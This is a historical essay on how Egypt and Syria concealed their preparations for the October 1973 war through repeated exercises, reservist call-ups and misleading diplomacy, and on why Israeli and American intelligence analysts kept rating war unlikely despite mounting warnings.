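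Avraham Adan, who led an Israeli tank division in the war, later described what the Israelis saw from the east bank of the Suez Canal. Egyptian engineers cut graduated slopes along the canal and built high ramparts with firing positions. Opposite Balah Island, Egyptian troops practised a river crossing and used water jets to breach barriers. The Israelis admired the equipment and concluded that an army training in front of them could have "no serious intentions".

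That conclusion assumes that a country planning an attack can choose to train in secret. Egypt probably had little choice, because its method needed years of practice. Przybyło describes bridging crews who put up and took down a bridge twice a day for four years, and a unit that spent three years learning only how to run a fuel pipeline across water. Training on that scale was hard to hide, and the Egyptians gained more by letting Israel get used to it.

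Egypt and Syria had a model in the Soviet doctrine of military deception, *maskirovka*, which recommended moving into an attack directly from large manoeuvres. An exercise gives a commander an innocent reason to bring his units up to strength and close to the front. The Soviet army had used exercises to disguise its preparations for invading Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the method was well known by 1973.

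Egypt probably did not start the exercises to deceive anyone. In *Strategic deception in the October War*, Mansour (2023), a researcher at an Egyptian policy institute, dates work on the deception plan to May 1971, when Sadat put Ahmad Ismail in charge of general intelligence. Mansour writes that the plan went into effect on 26 October 1972, when Ismail became war minister. Przybyło dates regular efforts to mislead Israel from 1970, and Tovy writes that the team that ran the plan started only several months before the war. Even the earliest of these dates is two years after the first exercise. The Egyptians seem to have noticed at some point that Israel was used to the exercises, and to have built the plan around that.

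### Twenty-two call-ups

The reservist call-ups also had the ordinary purpose of testing a new mobilisation system. After the defeat of 1967, Egypt kept all its soldiers in uniform, and it had little use for a reserve until the middle of 1972. Its old mobilisation system existed mostly on paper, and the army had never tested it before 1967. The general staff studied the Swiss, Swedish and Israeli systems and chose one like Sweden's, with computer-managed records. Shazly estimated that the new system could get a reservist to his unit in 24 to 72 hours.

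In his memoir, Shazly says that the army called up reservists and sent them home 22 times in 1973. That is about one call-up every 12 days. The number of men, the type of unit and the length of service varied.

Later writers repeat the figure but disagree on what it covers. Edmondson applies it to the months up to September and describes the final call-ups separately, while Przybyło applies it to the whole period from January to October. Both take it from Shazly, so they do not confirm each other. Przybyło also finds Shazly unreliable about his own role. Shazly claimed that he found only defensive plans when he became chief of staff in 1971, although offensive ones already existed, and Przybyło thinks he wanted to appear to be the sole architect of the crossing. A total of about twenty is plausible, but these accounts cite no Israeli record that supports it.

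The effect of the call-ups on Israel is less certain than their number. Przybyło writes that the Israelis stopped paying attention to them, but again cites Shazly, who could not see what Aman's analysts were noticing. Every earlier call-up had ended with the men going home, and Israel had seen no war follow.

Abouseada adds that the army timed the call-ups so that most of its reservists would be ready when the attack began. If so, the call-ups supplied men for the war as well as making Israel less alert.

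### TAHRIR 41, from the first convoys to 6 October

Egypt began preparing long before the exercise. Abouseada says the army moved its attacking troops into place over four months. It sent the bridging equipment forward several weeks before October. This risked exposing the plan, because a convoy carrying bridges needed hundreds of vehicles, and Egypt had little reason to send bridges to the canal except to cross it.

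Egyptian convoys carried bridging equipment to the canal zone, where the crews hid some of it near the water before the convoys returned west. They did this several times in different areas. Israeli observers could see convoys come and go as they would in training, which conditioned them to expect such movements and concealed the growing stock of equipment on the west bank. By the time the exercise began, everything needed for the first stage of the crossing was in place.

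Egypt announced in advance that the exercise would run from 1 to 7 October. Israel knew the exercise's guidelines and scenario, and the IDF judged it the same as earlier years' exercises. On 22 September, Sadat and Assad ordered their war ministers to attack on 6 October, and from then on a few people knew that the exercise would not end as announced.

On 27 September Cairo Radio announced a call-up of reservists, which Tovy's chapter in Rein puts at about 140,000 men. Edmondson, following Shazly, reports a second call-up on 30 September and says the army had set 7 October as the release date for the men called up on the 27th. The last day of the exercise was also 7 October. Israel could therefore fit both the reservists' arrival and their expected departure into a timetable it already knew.

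The exercise opened on 1 October. In its scenario, the army crossed the canal, destroyed the Bar-Lev Line and conquered all of Sinai within seven days. Anyone who accepted the Concept knew that Egypt could not do this. Egypt's earlier Plan 200 for the same campaign had allowed 12 days, and General Fawzi, then war minister, had described even that as a simulation. The orders for TAHRIR 41 therefore looked unrealistic.

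Tovy counts this goal as one of the main deceptive measures. That may give the planners too much credit, because the exercises had followed the same broad scenario since 1968 and the simplest course in 1973 was to keep it. Either way, the goal misled Israel. Egypt could carry out the crossing that began the scenario but not the conquest that followed, so Israeli analysts who judged the plan by its final goal had no reason to worry about the crossing.

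During the exercise, units moved up to the canal to train and then withdrew, leaving some of their men behind with orders to stay hidden. Egypt used the same method with the convoys. Egypt's own sand rampart on the west bank, about 40 metres high, hid these men from the Israeli side. An article from RIEAS, a research institute in Athens, argues that Israeli analysts should have asked whether they were seeing something familiar or something new that only looked familiar. Here, an observer would have had to compare what went up to the canal with what came back to answer that question.

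Egypt released reservists on 4 October, two days before the attack. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence* says the Egyptian media reported 20,000 men sent home, the same figure Edmondson takes from Shazly. Tovy says only that the army released "many" of the men called up on 27 September and promised to release the others when the exercise ended. If the figures of 140,000 called up and 20,000 released are both right, only one in seven had gone home. The release did little to weaken Egypt's forces, because the regular army would do most of the fighting and these reservists did not belong to front-line units.

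Other announcements also suggested that no war was coming. Soldiers could apply for leave to make the pilgrimage to Mecca, and units had to draw up lists of those who wanted to go. The army sent these instructions over open radio channels so that Israel would intercept them. Military colleges told their cadets to resume classes on 9 October. Newspapers announced a sailing race in which the commander of the navy would take part.

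Until the morning of the attack, Israeli lookouts could see Egyptian soldiers walking along the canal without helmets or weapons, swimming and fishing. Commanders had posted some of the fishermen there on purpose. Most of the other men were behaving naturally, because nobody had told them they were about to go to war.

### Who in the Egyptian army knew?

The general staff told its officers about the attack one level at a time, from the top down. Accounts agree on this but not on the dates. In the most gradual version, word took five days to pass from the two army commanders to the platoons. Tovy says brigade commanders had a day less notice than in that version, and Przybyło says even division commanders learned only six hours before the attack.

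| Level of command | Most gradual version | Tovy, in Rein | Przybyło |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1 October | not given | 3 October |
| Division | 3 October | 3 October | 6 October, 08:00 |
| Brigade | 4 October | 5 October | 6 October, 10:00 |
| Battalion | 5 October | 5 October | 6 October, 12:00 |
| Company | 5 October | not given | not given |
| Platoon | 6 October, six hours before the attack | not given | not given |

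The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* (2014) reports testimony that Shmuel Gonen, the former head of Israel's Southern Command, gave to the Agranat Commission about the IDF's questioning of 281 captured Egyptian officers. Only 18 of them had known by 4 October that an attack was coming, and seven more had learned by 5 October, so about 91 per cent still did not know the day before the war.

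These figures do not fit any of the timetables neatly. If every battalion and company commander learned on 5 October, more than seven of the prisoners should have found out that day, unless most of them held junior posts. If Przybyło's hours are right, hardly anyone below army headquarters should have known before 6 October, yet 25 of the prisoners said they did. Captured officers are not a random sample, and some may have guessed that an attack was coming or misremembered the date. The survey is still good evidence that the great majority of officers went into TAHRIR 41 believing it was an exercise.

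This made the cover much stronger. Gonen said that just before the war, Israeli troops caught an Egyptian patrol on their side of the line and questioned it, and that the prisoners did not know of any attack. Prisoners like these could mislead Israel even with truthful answers, and so could ordinary radio traffic between units that thought they were training.

Few armies could attack at such short notice, but Egypt's could because each unit had practised its one task for years and, in Przybyło's account, knew the crossing plan by heart. A battalion commander who heard the news at noon did not have to plan anything new. This repetition had also made the exercises look harmless.

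In February 2024 the Egyptian defence ministry published hundreds of documents from the war, which revealed some of the thinking behind the secrecy. An Arabic article about the release in the magazine Al Majalla, *وثائق حرب أكتوبر 1973... ثغرة الدفرسوار و"الخداع الإستراتيجي"*, quotes a top-secret report that the head of Egypt's senior military academy wrote during the preparations for war. He warned that people would pass on what they heard, even without meaning harm, so leaders should restrict true information about strategic plans. He added that leaders could use this habit to spread information quickly.

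Sadat applied this rule to his own government, where only a few civilians knew that war was coming. The foreign minister was in the United States when it began, and the finance minister had gone to Britain.

### Stories, speeches and diplomacy

The team that ran the deception plan released statements to Arab and foreign media about missing weapons, badly maintained equipment and an army unready for war. Tovy gives an example from March 1973, when the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* quoted Jim Hoagland, the *Washington Post* correspondent in Cairo. His Egyptian sources said that the country's air defences had been wide open since the summer of 1972 and that maintenance was very poor. They also said that most of the military thought going back to war would be suicidal.

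It is hard to say how much of this was false. The Egyptian army was in a bad state in the months after the Soviet advisers left, and recovered as the war approached. Many of its senior officers had opposed an early war. Hoagland's sources may have been part of the plan, or they may have been telling a reporter what they thought. Even a report that was true at first can mislead if people keep repeating it after it has stopped being true.

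The team also spread rumours of a serious quarrel between Egypt and Syria, which made a joint attack seem even less likely.

The stories about Sadat's health were more clearly invented. In September he attended a conference of non-aligned states in Algeria, and he was later reported to have returned ill and exhausted. He stayed out of public view for several days before the attack. Egyptian intelligence began looking for a house in Europe where he could supposedly be treated.

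Sadat had called 1971 the "Year of Decision" and kept threatening war in 1972, but each time nothing happened. By 1973, according to Jewish Virtual Library, Israeli intelligence thought his threats were empty. From June 1973 his speeches also became milder. In July, at celebrations of the 1952 officers' revolution, he spoke of putting more diplomatic pressure on Israel through the United Nations. In other speeches he said that Egypt should concentrate on its economy in the near term. *Fifty years on*, Ahram Online's summary of an Egyptian book on the war, describes how he softened Nasser's slogan that only force could regain what force had taken. At one point he even said he was ready to make peace with Israel and recognise its right to exist.

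The threats made later threats less believable, while the mild speeches gave Israel reason to think that Sadat had changed his policy. Aman could use both as evidence for the same estimate. Zeira took Sadat's speech of 27 September as a sign that war was not imminent.

Egyptian diplomats stayed busy until the war began. According to Mansour, Egypt told its missions abroad on 27 September to adopt a peaceful tone about Sinai in meetings and private conversation. In New York, the Egyptian foreign minister accepted an American invitation to lunch, which most Arab foreign ministers declined, and urged Washington to help find a settlement. The foreign ministry announced that Princess Margaret, the British queen's sister, would visit Cairo on 7 October. Egypt also invited the Romanian defence minister for 8 October.

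### What may not have been deception

Egyptian accounts written after the war tend to treat everything that misled Israel as part of the plan. Mansour's list includes the expulsion of the Soviet advisers in July 1972, Sadat's tour of the Gulf states in August 1973 and his choice of an American company to build an oil pipeline from Suez to the Mediterranean. All three may have made Egypt look peaceful, but that does not show that Sadat did any of them for that reason.

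The expulsion is the most doubtful case of deception, since Sadat had other motives for it. In his memoir, which Edmondson quotes, he wrote that the Soviet Union, the West and Israel all misread the decision and that their mistake "in fact served my strategy". That describes the expulsion's effect, which he may have noticed only afterwards. The press stories that used the expulsion to advertise Egypt's weakness are better candidates, since their purpose was to mislead.

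The diplomacy is just as hard to classify. Tovy's chapter in Rein concludes that nobody can be certain whether the meetings with American officials were part of the plan. The foreign minister did not know about the deception, so he presumably meant what he said. Sadat may have been using him as cover, or may have kept both war and a settlement open in case the Americans made an acceptable offer. Both could be true, because a leader who would accept a good settlement but fight without one can negotiate sincerely while his army prepares.

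The Egyptian press also wrote a great deal about using Arab oil to put pressure on the United States. Tovy treats these articles as part of the deception, because they suggested that Egypt had found a substitute for war. But the threat was real, and Arab producers imposed an oil embargo during the fighting. Israelis who took the articles seriously were right to expect pressure over oil but wrong to think that Egypt would use it instead of its army.

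There is also no proof that Egypt meant its earlier threats and alarms to wear Israel down. Mansour says that Sadat's warnings of war in 1971 and 1972 were mainly for Egyptians angry about the stalemate. Tovy finds it unclear whether Egypt intended to attack in May 1973. The documents in Al Majalla show that early that year Egyptian commanders were considering several moonlit periods between February and December for an attack. So a spring attack could have been a real option that Sadat gave up, and the false alarm that followed may have helped him only by accident.

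The 2024 release, for which a ministry committee reviewed the papers and published those it thought suitable, has not resolved these questions. An order written before the event that gave deception as the reason would settle them. The evidence for the military measures comes close, because units hid equipment and men under orders. For most of the diplomacy, historians still have to guess at Sadat's motives from the results.

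### The air battle of 13 September and the Syrian build-up

Syria had less to hide. Its army was stationed a few hundred metres to several kilometres from the Israelis, was made up of regular troops on alert all year, and had no canal to cross. So it could move from a defensive to an offensive position quickly and with few visible preparations. It still had to bring up enough tanks, guns and aircraft to attack, and by late September Israel could see them.

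An air battle gave Israel an explanation for Syria's military build-up. On 13 September Syrian fighters challenged Israeli aircraft on a reconnaissance flight over Syria and Lebanon. The Israelis shot down 12 Syrian MiGs and lost one aircraft, and Israeli leaders expected Syria to take some revenge. Over the next two weeks Syria cancelled leave, called up reservists and took over civilian vehicles. By 30 September almost its whole army was in positions from which it could attack.

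After such a defeat, a Syrian build-up had two possible explanations other than all-out war. Syria might have feared another Israeli strike and moved its forces forward to defend itself, or it might have been planning a small reprisal, such as a raid or a one-day battle in the northern Golan, and wanted its army ready for the Israeli response. Israeli intelligence considered both. Either would put tanks, guns and aircraft near the front, as would preparation for an all-out war, so analysts could not tell from the build-up alone which explanation was right. Under the Concept, Syria would not start an all-out war as long as Egypt stayed at peace.

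There is no sign that Syria arranged the battle. It began with an Israeli flight, and Syria is unlikely to have sacrificed 12 aircraft for a cover story three weeks before it needed them. Egypt and Syria were already planning the joint attack, so the build-up would have come anyway, but the battle happened to make it easier to explain.

Much less is known about what Syria did deliberately, because its senior commanders and politicians have not published memoirs as the Egyptians have, and its archives are closed to researchers. Tovy, in Rein, judges the Syrian plan less sophisticated than the Egyptian one but credits the army with strict secrecy, since its commanders learned only on the morning of 6 October that they would go to war that day. This secrecy helped conceal the attack, but nothing in the record shows that Syria ran a long series of exercises to condition Israel, as Egypt did.

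On 30 September the Israeli general staff looked at both fronts together. The Syrian army needed no further preparation for war, and the Egyptian army was about to start a major exercise. The staff concluded that Egypt did not intend to fight and that Syria was therefore unlikely to launch more than a limited attack. They had a harmless explanation for each army's readiness, a lost air battle for Syria and an annual exercise for Egypt, but neither explained why both armies were ready at the same time.

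## Why did the warnings not change the estimate?

Israel went through two war scares in the ten months before October 1973, and both times Aman correctly predicted that there would be no war. The warnings in the last two weeks were better than the earlier ones, but the people who received them had twice seen Zeira doubt an alarm and turn out to be right.

### The alarm of December 1972

In November 1972, a few weeks after Sadat dismissed his war minister, Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered the army to open fire at the end of December and then prepare for something bigger. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* also describes warlike speeches by Sadat and his officials, and large quantities of advanced equipment moving to the canal, both consistent with the reports. The Mossad's sources added that Sadat might not go through with the plan.

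Meir called her advisers together on 1 December. Dayan expected shooting incidents on the canal early in 1973. Zeira put the chance of a crossing at "close to zero". He thought a helicopter raid into Sinai to fire a few rockets, mainly for propaganda, was a little more likely. Elazar accepted Aman's estimate but wanted the army to prepare anyway, because Sadat "can do illogical and stupid things". Zamir came closest to predicting what happened ten months later. He said that Sadat, together with Syria, would start "a small war" of the kind his army was training for, though he did not expect fighting along the whole canal.

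Two days later Zeira told the cabinet that opening fire would be "an illogical act" for Egypt, though he granted that logic did not always work in the region. At least five ministers objected to relying so heavily on logic. Meir was sceptical too: "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." Yet the meeting closed with a decision about shelling Syrian villages if Syria bombed Israeli settlements. The Archives' account mentions no decision about what Egypt would have to do before Israel changed its estimate. Within weeks, news came that Sadat had backed down for the time being.

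### Blue-White, and the war that did not come in May

More alarming reports began in April 1973. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making* reports that Zeira told ministers on 24 April that "authorized sources" expected Egypt and Syria to attack by air and land within a month. He still rated the likelihood as low.

Besides Egypt's awareness of its own weakness, Zeira relied on the attitude of the superpowers. He said that the Soviet Union kept telling the Arabs that a war would be a disaster, and that the United States did not want one either. INSS compares this with a General Staff discussion eight days earlier, where a speaker who was most likely Zeira had been more careful. That speaker also said that the Russians opposed war, but he thought the Egyptians would fight anyway if they decided to, and that they relied less on Moscow since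 expelling the Soviet advisers. Zeira's long survey to the cabinet left the opposite impression, that Egypt could not ignore Soviet wishes.

Elazar took the threat more seriously, and the Blue-White alert, with its limited call-up of reservists, was largely his response. But he was not afraid of war. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown*, he said at Meir's home on 18 April that Israel did not want one, but that if it came he favoured a blow from which the Arabs would need years to recover. The war he had mobilised for did not come, and *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*, Cohen and Davis's paper on the American side of the failure, calls the expense of Israel's mobilisation considerable.

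Zeira gained from the same outcome. The journalist Abraham Rabinovich writes in The Jerusalem Post's *Yom Kippur War* (2026) that Zeira had been the only member of the General Staff to say there would be no war, and that his apparent success discouraged his superiors from challenging him again. Harold Ford similarly writes, in an essay in CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), that Elazar had predicted war, military intelligence had disagreed, and the result made the intelligence officers more credible.

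Historians disagree about whether Zeira had judged Egypt correctly or had been lucky. Ford says Sadat staged a false war scare in May to lull the Israelis. Rabinovich says Sadat meant to attack and stood down only because Assad asked him to wait for Soviet weapons, including anti-aircraft missiles.

Neither man cites an Egyptian document for his version. The arms shipments of that spring are some evidence for Rabinovich's. According to Cohen and Davis, the CIA reported in May that other Arab states had sent Egypt more than fifty Mirage aircraft, that Algeria had sent or promised aircraft to Egypt and Syria, and that Morocco had agreed to station troops in Syria. They argue that these governments would not have paid for this unless they expected an attack. But the aircraft would have been just as useful in October, so the shipments are weak evidence that an attack was planned for May. The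 Egyptian papers published in 2024 also suggest that a spring attack was a real option rather than a bluff.

If that is right, Marwan's April warning was sound when he sent it, and Zeira's forecast came true because Syria was still waiting for its missiles. People in Jerusalem could not have known this, but they did know that two alarms had passed without a war and that the second had been expensive.

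### King Hussein's visit

Rabinovich counts 11 warnings from foreign intelligence sources in September 1973. The Israeli journalist Amnon Lord, in *Intelligence Failure or Paralysis?*, also finds that Israel did not lack intelligence or alerts.

The most distinguished of these sources was King Hussein of Jordan, who flew to Israel secretly on 25 September. According to Brookings, he brought his prime minister and his intelligence chief. Two weeks earlier he had met Sadat and Assad in Cairo, where they discussed the possibility of war if diplomacy made no progress. Ynetnews quotes him telling Meir that a "very, very sensitive source" in Syria had reported that units supposed to be in training had moved into pre-attack positions over the previous two days, with their aircraft and missiles, "all disguised as exercises". Hussein added that nobody could be sure whether this meant anything.

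Meir asked whether Syria would start something without Egypt. Hussein answered: "I don't think so. I believe they will cooperate."

Israeli officers were listening from behind a one-way mirror. One of them, Reuven Hazak of the security service Shin Bet, later testified that an Aman officer named Zizi Kanizar jumped up and said "War!", and that Meir told her assistant afterwards, "This will be bad." He gave this account long after the event, when everyone involved had reason to remember being alarmed. What happened next is clearer. Meir informed Dayan, who checked with Aman and Elazar and was told that Syria was at worst preparing a limited reprisal for the 12 MiGs it had lost on 13 September. Meir flew to a conference in Strasbourg the next day.

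That explanation dealt with the Syrian half of the warning. According to Ynetnews, Hussein's remark about Egypt dropped out of the intelligence discussions, and Kanizar failed to interest Aman's commanders in it. For anyone who accepted the Concept, the remark about Egypt was more important, because a Syrian army in attack positions was not very dangerous if Syria would not fight alone, and Hussein had just said that it would not be alone. However, he gave no date and did not claim to have seen an Egyptian plan.

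### Two officers who disagreed

On 1 October, the day TAHRIR 41 opened, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov wrote a paper saying that the Egyptian deployment pointed to war despite the exercise. He was a junior intelligence officer at Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the canal. On 3 October he wrote again, listing facts which suggested that the exercise, officially Egypt's annual manoeuvres, was a cover. His superior, Lieutenant-Colonel David Gedaliah, kept Siman-Tov's view out of the command's intelligence report. Zeira learned of the papers only after the war, and the Agranat Commission recommended that Gedaliah leave intelligence work.

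Something similar happened to a more senior officer, Aviezer Ya'ari, who ran Aman's Syrian section. Shortly before the war, he went outside the usual channels and told Northern Command that he thought war was likely in October. *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* (Keinon) reports his testimony to the Commission that Shalev, the head of research, summoned him and said it was not his job to pass on personal assessments. When Ya'ari asked what he should have told Northern Command, Shalev answered that "nothing is happening". Ya'ari's daily report for 3 October omitted his earlier warning. He told the Commission, "I need to blame myself for not screaming to the heavens."

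The rule against officers sending private forecasts to field commanders kept Israel's leaders from learning that their analysts disagreed, though an intelligence service has good reasons for such a rule. When Shalev briefed Meir on 3 October, she heard one estimate for both fronts. She could reasonably have thought that the analysts watching each army supported it, although the head of the Syrian section had recently argued the opposite.

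### The photographs and the Soviet flights

On 4 October an Israeli aircraft photographed the canal front. By Friday morning, the 5th, Aman's interpreters had counted roughly 1,100 Egyptian guns there, about 300 more than ten days earlier, and could see crossing equipment close to the water. Elazar and Dayan learned of the results that morning. But an exercise that rehearsed a crossing would also bring guns and bridges to the canal, and since each year's exercise had been bigger than the last, a record number of guns did not settle whether this was one. Aman also thought the Egyptians might be nervous about an Israeli attack.

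The other news that night was harder to explain. *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014), which reproduces an Israel State Archives text, describes reports that the Soviet Union had sent a fleet of aircraft to take home the families of its advisers in Egypt and Syria. Zeira told the General Staff that 11 Soviet transport planes had landed in the two countries and, according to Israel National News, said he did not know what they were for.

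Moscow had no reason to fly out women and children because of an Egyptian exercise. Two explanations without an Arab attack were still possible. The Soviets might have expected Israel to strike, or they might have quarrelled with their clients again, as in July 1972. A quarrel was a poor explanation because it had to involve both Egypt and Syria on the same night. Fear of an Israeli strike was a better one, but the Israelis knew they were not planning a strike, so the Soviets would have had to be seriously mistaken.

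Elazar responded by putting the regular army on its highest alert without calling up the reserves. Aman still rated war a "low probability". The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned* quotes declassified papers that describe the odds in those last days as "lower than low".

### Marwan's message and the last morning

Late on 5 October, Marwan told Zamir in London that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. He put the chance at "99 percent", leaving one percent in case Sadat changed his mind. He had given wrong dates before, but this time he offered details that Israel could check. According to the telegram translated by Israel State Archives, Egyptian warships had left for Tobruk in Libya, and Egyptian airliners had flown from London and Munich to Benghazi without their passengers. Marwan had gone to Libya two days earlier to arrange both moves.

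The telegram also described the limited plan. After the crossing, the army would take a strip about ten kilometres deep and try to hold it, and it did not intend to reach the passes in the first stage. Whatever Marwan had left out of his earlier reports, he reported this on the last night. He also said that Egypt's new medium-range missiles were not yet operational and that 12 pilots training on the MiG-23 in the Soviet Union would not be back in time. By the Concept's criteria, Egypt was still not ready for the war it was going to start the next day.

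Zamir reminded Marwan of an earlier report that a war might develop out of a large Egyptian exercise, and Marwan answered that this was now happening. Israel had therefore received a warning about this method before October. Marwan added that the Egyptians were surprised at how little Israel had reacted, and thought the Israelis were either so confident that they were waiting to destroy the Egyptian army, or did not understand how serious the situation was.

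Marwan's message persuaded Meir and Elazar. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records Meir's reply to the telephone call at 03:50: "I knew that this would happen". The message had less effect on Aman. Zeira passed the warning on to the army, but a historian quoted by Ynetnews says that he was still trying that morning to persuade the others that war would not break out. Israel Hayom's *Declassified Yom Kippur War archives highlight painful intel lapses* (2023) describes an intelligence brief that went out an hour and a half before the attack. The brief acknowledged signals that Egypt and Syria planned to start a war "in the near future", but it did not accept that they might already have decided to, on the grounds that both knew they had no chance of success. Rabinovich writes that Zeira did not admit he had been wrong until an interview in 2025, when he was 97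 and dying.

Some historians doubt that the estimate mattered so much. On the evening of 6 October, Meir told Israelis on television that the attack had not surprised their country, although when the sirens interrupted her cabinet meeting at about 14:00 she had said, "So they did surprise us, after all." Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*, accepts her televised account. He argues that the leaders expected a war in the second half of 1973, and that they held back the reserves and a pre-emptive strike for political reasons settled long before. The records of 6 October support him about the strike. Kissinger had advised Israel's ambassadors never to let it look like the side that started a war, and Meir turned down Elazar's proposal to attack first for that reason, although she was "very drawn to it". The records do not support him about the reserves, because Meir approved a large call-up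 within hours of becoming convinced that war was coming.

### The taps that nobody switched on

Aman had prepared a source for just such a crisis. In the spring of 1973, according to Rabinovich, a helicopter flew technicians and a commando escort into Egypt at night. They landed near military communications centres and tapped the telephone lines of units that would take part in preparations for war. The Israelis called the taps the "special means" and could switch them on remotely, reportedly from Zeira's own office. After tests showed that the taps worked, Aman turned them off because using them made the Egyptians more likely to find them.

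In the week before the war, Elazar asked Zeira twice whether he had picked up anything relevant. Zeira gave him the impression that the taps were working and had produced nothing of interest, but they were off. Colonel Yoel Ben-Porat, who ran Aman's signals intelligence, had asked for permission to use them, but Zeira still feared that using them would expose them.

Zeira had some reason to be cautious, since a tap is most useful on the day before a war, and using it at every alarm could expose it before then. But he had no doubt about his estimate that war was not near. Doubt would have been the best reason to use a secret source, and without any, he judged that the risk of exposure outweighed what he might learn.

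Elazar had asked twice whether the taps were on, and Zeira's answer did more harm than the taps being off. It led Elazar to believe that Israel was listening to the Egyptian army and hearing nothing unusual, which would have been real evidence against war. If he had known the taps were off, he could have ordered Aman to switch them on, or at least given less weight to Zeira's confidence.

The taps would not necessarily have revealed the attack. About nine in ten of the Egyptian officers Israel later captured still did not know about it the day before. For most of that week, the men on those lines would have been talking about an exercise, because they thought they were in one. The taps would have helped only if they reached the few senior officers who knew and those officers were careless on the telephone.

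### What Washington believed

American intelligence reached almost the same estimate as Israel's, even though it had different sources and no army at risk.

American intelligence had understood Sadat's motives rather well in the spring. In a National Intelligence Estimate of 17 May, the agencies jointly judged that his threats were consistent both with preparing to fight and with trying to stimulate diplomacy. Penney, in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, quotes their judgement that Egypt, if it attacked, would be acting "in spite of the military consequences" and not because it expected to gain anything on the battlefield. That is close to what Sadat had decided. But the agencies also judged that Egypt could not seize and keep any part of Sinai, and that major fighting was unlikely in the next few weeks.

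Roger Merrick, an analyst in the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, went further that month. He wrote that without a credible American peace initiative, the chance of war within six months was better than even. By 30 September, his own bureau was telling Kissinger that an attack was "dubious". War began in the fifth month after Merrick's paper, which a later review, quoted by the National Security Archive, called "a case of wisdom lost".

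CIA agents supplied more concrete warnings in September. According to a mid-September report, the Syrian movements were preparations for war disguised as training, and senior Egyptian and Syrian officers had planned a joint operation whose troop movements would look like exercises. Another report, on 29 September, described a Syrian plan to attack the Golan with at least four divisions on an 80-kilometre front. The CIA therefore had reports of both the attack and its cover two days before TAHRIR 41 began, but sent them to very few readers. Many other agent reports had turned out to be wrong, and on 3 October the CIA circulated a Syrian officer's view that the build-up was defensive.

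On 30 September Kissinger, secretary of state for about a week, asked for assessments because the Syrian tanks worried him. The CIA replied that the military moves looked "very ominous", but that everything Sadat had done since the spring pointed to political and economic pressure. On 5 October it said that the Egyptians did not appear to be preparing an offensive. Its bulletin of 6 October listed the Soviet evacuation, the guns and tanks on the canal and a call-up of reserves "more realistic" than in earlier exercises, but concluded that an attack would make little sense for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for Assad. Later that day, after news of the fighting arrived, the committee responsible for warning still found no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive.

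*NSA Was Right* (Keeley, 2023) argues from the declassified histories of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, that by September the agency expected an Egyptian attack. It was sending out about 200 reports a week on Egyptian and Syrian preparations, more than most analysts could read. Egypt had also tightened the security of its military communications, which the NSA's specialists thought was important. On 4 October the agency took the unusual step of sending someone to the CIA to make the case in person. It chose a young officer, whom Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* calls an intern, and she convinced nobody. According to Keeley, CIA analysts took whatever the NSA sent as further evidence of an exercise.

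Most of the NSA's reports from those weeks are still secret, and an agency's own history is likely to favor the agency. But a separate congressional inquiry also found that the NSA had often been right and that the people who read its reports had not understood them.

The CIA's analysts found it hard to contradict Israel about its own safety. Penney writes that they assumed the Israelis would detect any major attack and then ask Washington for help, so the lack of a request seemed reassuring. Charles Allen, a former CIA officer, told New Hampshire Public Radio's *The CIA And The Hazards Of Middle East Forecasting* (2013) that Israel's replies to American questions had a "tremendous effect" on the agency's assessments. Ford reports that some senior estimators at the Pentagon's intelligence agency accepted Israeli judgements uncritically and overruled more worried junior analysts. According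 to Jewish Virtual Library, the Israelis were themselves wavering by 4 October and had asked the Americans for guidance, but received none.

Kissinger later suspected that Israel had played down the danger so that the United States could not use it to demand concessions. That motive may have influenced what Israeli diplomats passed on, but it cannot explain much of the error, because Zeira gave his own cabinet the same low estimate in secret. Kissinger also did not tell the CIA that Soviet leaders had warned him in May and June that the Arabs were serious about war. William Colby, the CIA's director, complained to him afterwards that the agency would have done better with such material.

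Colby ordered a review, which the intelligence agencies finished in December 1973. It found that the evidence, though not conclusive, had been "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", and that the analysts' main conclusions were "quite simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong. A search of everything issued before 6 October found no official statement that amounted to a warning. Cohen and Davis report that the review partly blamed trust in Israeli analysis, which had drawn attention towards signs that the Arabs wanted a peaceful solution. The agencies also cautioned that what seemed clear in December could not have seemed so clear in October.

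Kissinger had a simpler explanation, that Americans could not take seriously the idea of "starting an unwinnable war to restore self-respect". Rezk, in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur ‘intelligence failure’*, rejects the claim that analysts could not follow Arab reasoning. The May estimate supports her, because it shows that analysts could imagine why Sadat might fight a war he expected to lose. They failed to connect that motive with the army they could see at the canal.

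### One sign at a time

Analysts in both countries asked whether each new sign could be part of an exercise, and nearly always it could, as with the guns, the bridges and the reservists. Where an exercise did not fit, as with the Syrian army, they pointed to the air battle of 13 September. Each explanation was reasonable on its own. But by 5 October the official view required an unusually large Egyptian exercise, a Syrian army deployed at the same time for a different reason, and a Soviet evacuation that Zeira could not explain. Anyone who asked how likely all of these were together without a war should have been worried. According to the NSA's history, its analysts did examine the pieces separately and then put them together.

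Israel would have done better to decide beforehand which signs would not fit an ordinary exercise. It had the report that a war might grow out of an exercise, and it had five years of TAHRIR exercises for comparison. An officer could have written in September that an ordinary exercise would not leave bridging equipment at the canal when the convoys went home, coincide with a full Syrian deployment, or cause the Soviets to send their families away. There is no sign that anyone in authority did this. The list might have been poor, since believers in the Concept would have written it, and a strict one might have set off another expensive false alarm. But with a list, somebody would have had to explain on 5 October why the estimate was staying the same.

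In its written survey that day, Aman described the emergency deployment along the canal and conceded that it contained signs of an offensive. It still rated the probability of war as low because, as far as it could tell, the Egyptians had not changed their minds about the balance of forces. This was a belief about what the Egyptians were thinking, so Aman could not have refuted it by counting guns or bridges.

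## How can harmless repetition mislead a careful estimator?

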